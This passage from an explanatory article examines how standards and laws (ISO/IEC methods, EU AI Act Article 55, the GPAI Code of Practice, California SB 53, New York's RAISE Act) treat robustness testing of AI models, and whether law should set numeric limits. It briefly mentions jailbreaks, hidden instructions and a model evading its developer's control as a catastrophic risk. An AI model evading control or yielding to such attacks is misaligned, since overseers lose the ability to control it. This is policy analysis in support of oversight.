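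The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. The tester defines a set of inputs and a property to prove. One property is stability, which for the photograph of a car could mean that the label stays the same at every rotation up to 5 degrees. Another is sensitivity, or how much the output varies over the set. Neither property determines how large the set should be. A proof for rotations up to 1 degree would be as valid as one for 5 degrees, but much less useful.

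Proofs are often impossible for large networks, and the third part covers statistical methods instead. In a draft of that part, ISO/IEC notes that these methods let testers explore a wide range of a network's possible inputs and can reinforce any other robustness assessment.

The series can help a developer organise tests and name what those tests measured, and the JRC expects the European standard to build on such work. But following the series does not by itself give a system the AI Act's presumption of conformity. The JRC also notes that existing international standards don't address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

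### The most capable general-purpose models

A chatbot's developer may also have duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and carry out and document adversarial testing. The aim is to find and reduce EU-wide risks, so testing only for occasional rude answers would not be enough.

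The Commission's 2023 request for standards did not cover these duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, describes one way to meet them. Providers can choose whether to sign it. Under the amended Act, they can rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but such a code doesn't carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does.

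The Code's safety and security chapter covers attacks in more detail than Article 15. It requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and harmful retraining. Signatories must check whether people could get round those safeguards, and must usually bring in independent evaluators too.

They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining how they ran and scored the evaluations. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples give an official an idea of what the questions are like, but are far too few to check a failure rate. If a judge had missed harmful answers in 5% of cases, five random samples would include none of those cases 77% of the time.

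The Code requires signatories to define the levels of risk they consider acceptable and justify them to the AI Office. It does not set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of attacks.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess their safeguards and use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

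The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helps with weapons or evades its developer's control. Four harmful answers about self-harm in 520 prompts would be serious but would probably fall outside this definition.

SB 53 does not prescribe particular robustness tests or require an outside audit. A developer that never uses outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The developer must follow its own published framework, so the law can make the promises in it binding, but it doesn't strengthen vague or weak ones. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

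The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Negotiations with the governor brought the law much closer to California's. It now centres on a published framework and, like California's, lets developers define their own thresholds.

### Should the law set a number?

None of these European, international or American texts sets a numerical standard for adequate robustness testing. The numbers they contain determine which developers must comply, what counts as a catastrophe or how many samples to send.

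There are good reasons for the law not to set a single limit on failure rates. The acceptable rate depends on what happens when the system fails, so a recipe chatbot and a tool for dosing medicines need different limits. A limit on the attack success rate also means little without a fixed test, because developers could meet it by testing with fewer tries at each request. If the law fixed the test as well, developers could train their models on it, and attackers would soon move on to other methods.

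Regulators can set test coverage requirements when they have a suitable measure, as they do for critical flight software. No suitable measure exists yet for neural networks, since even very high neuron coverage is a poor indicator of failures.

Leaving everything open also has drawbacks. The company that wants to sell the system decides how strict its test should be, and the competitor with 29 tests saves money by choosing a weak threshold. A careful developer can't be sure that an authority will accept its choice, and may find out only after the product is on sale. Small firms have the fewest experts to work out what "appropriate" means.

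*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the planned European standards are too general, because a developer has to know which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where people will use it. In its request for the standards, the Commission recognised that developers need a range of technical options, but the planned standards did not offer that much detail. The paper proposes layered standards that take account of the use, the data and the type of model.

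A layer of standards specific to job-application tools could list the page layouts, languages and hidden instructions to test, and specify how to measure changes in ranking. A limit of 2% would then have a clear meaning, and would not have to suit medical devices as well. This would address most of the objections to a single number, but it would take time. The general robustness standard alone is still unfinished more than three years after the Commission requested it.

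Regulators could set the required number of tests sooner if they tied it to the developer's own claim. For example, a developer claiming a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, whatever the product, so 520 prompts would not be enough. Developers would still choose the rate, the inputs and the strength of the attack, so an authority would have to examine those separately.
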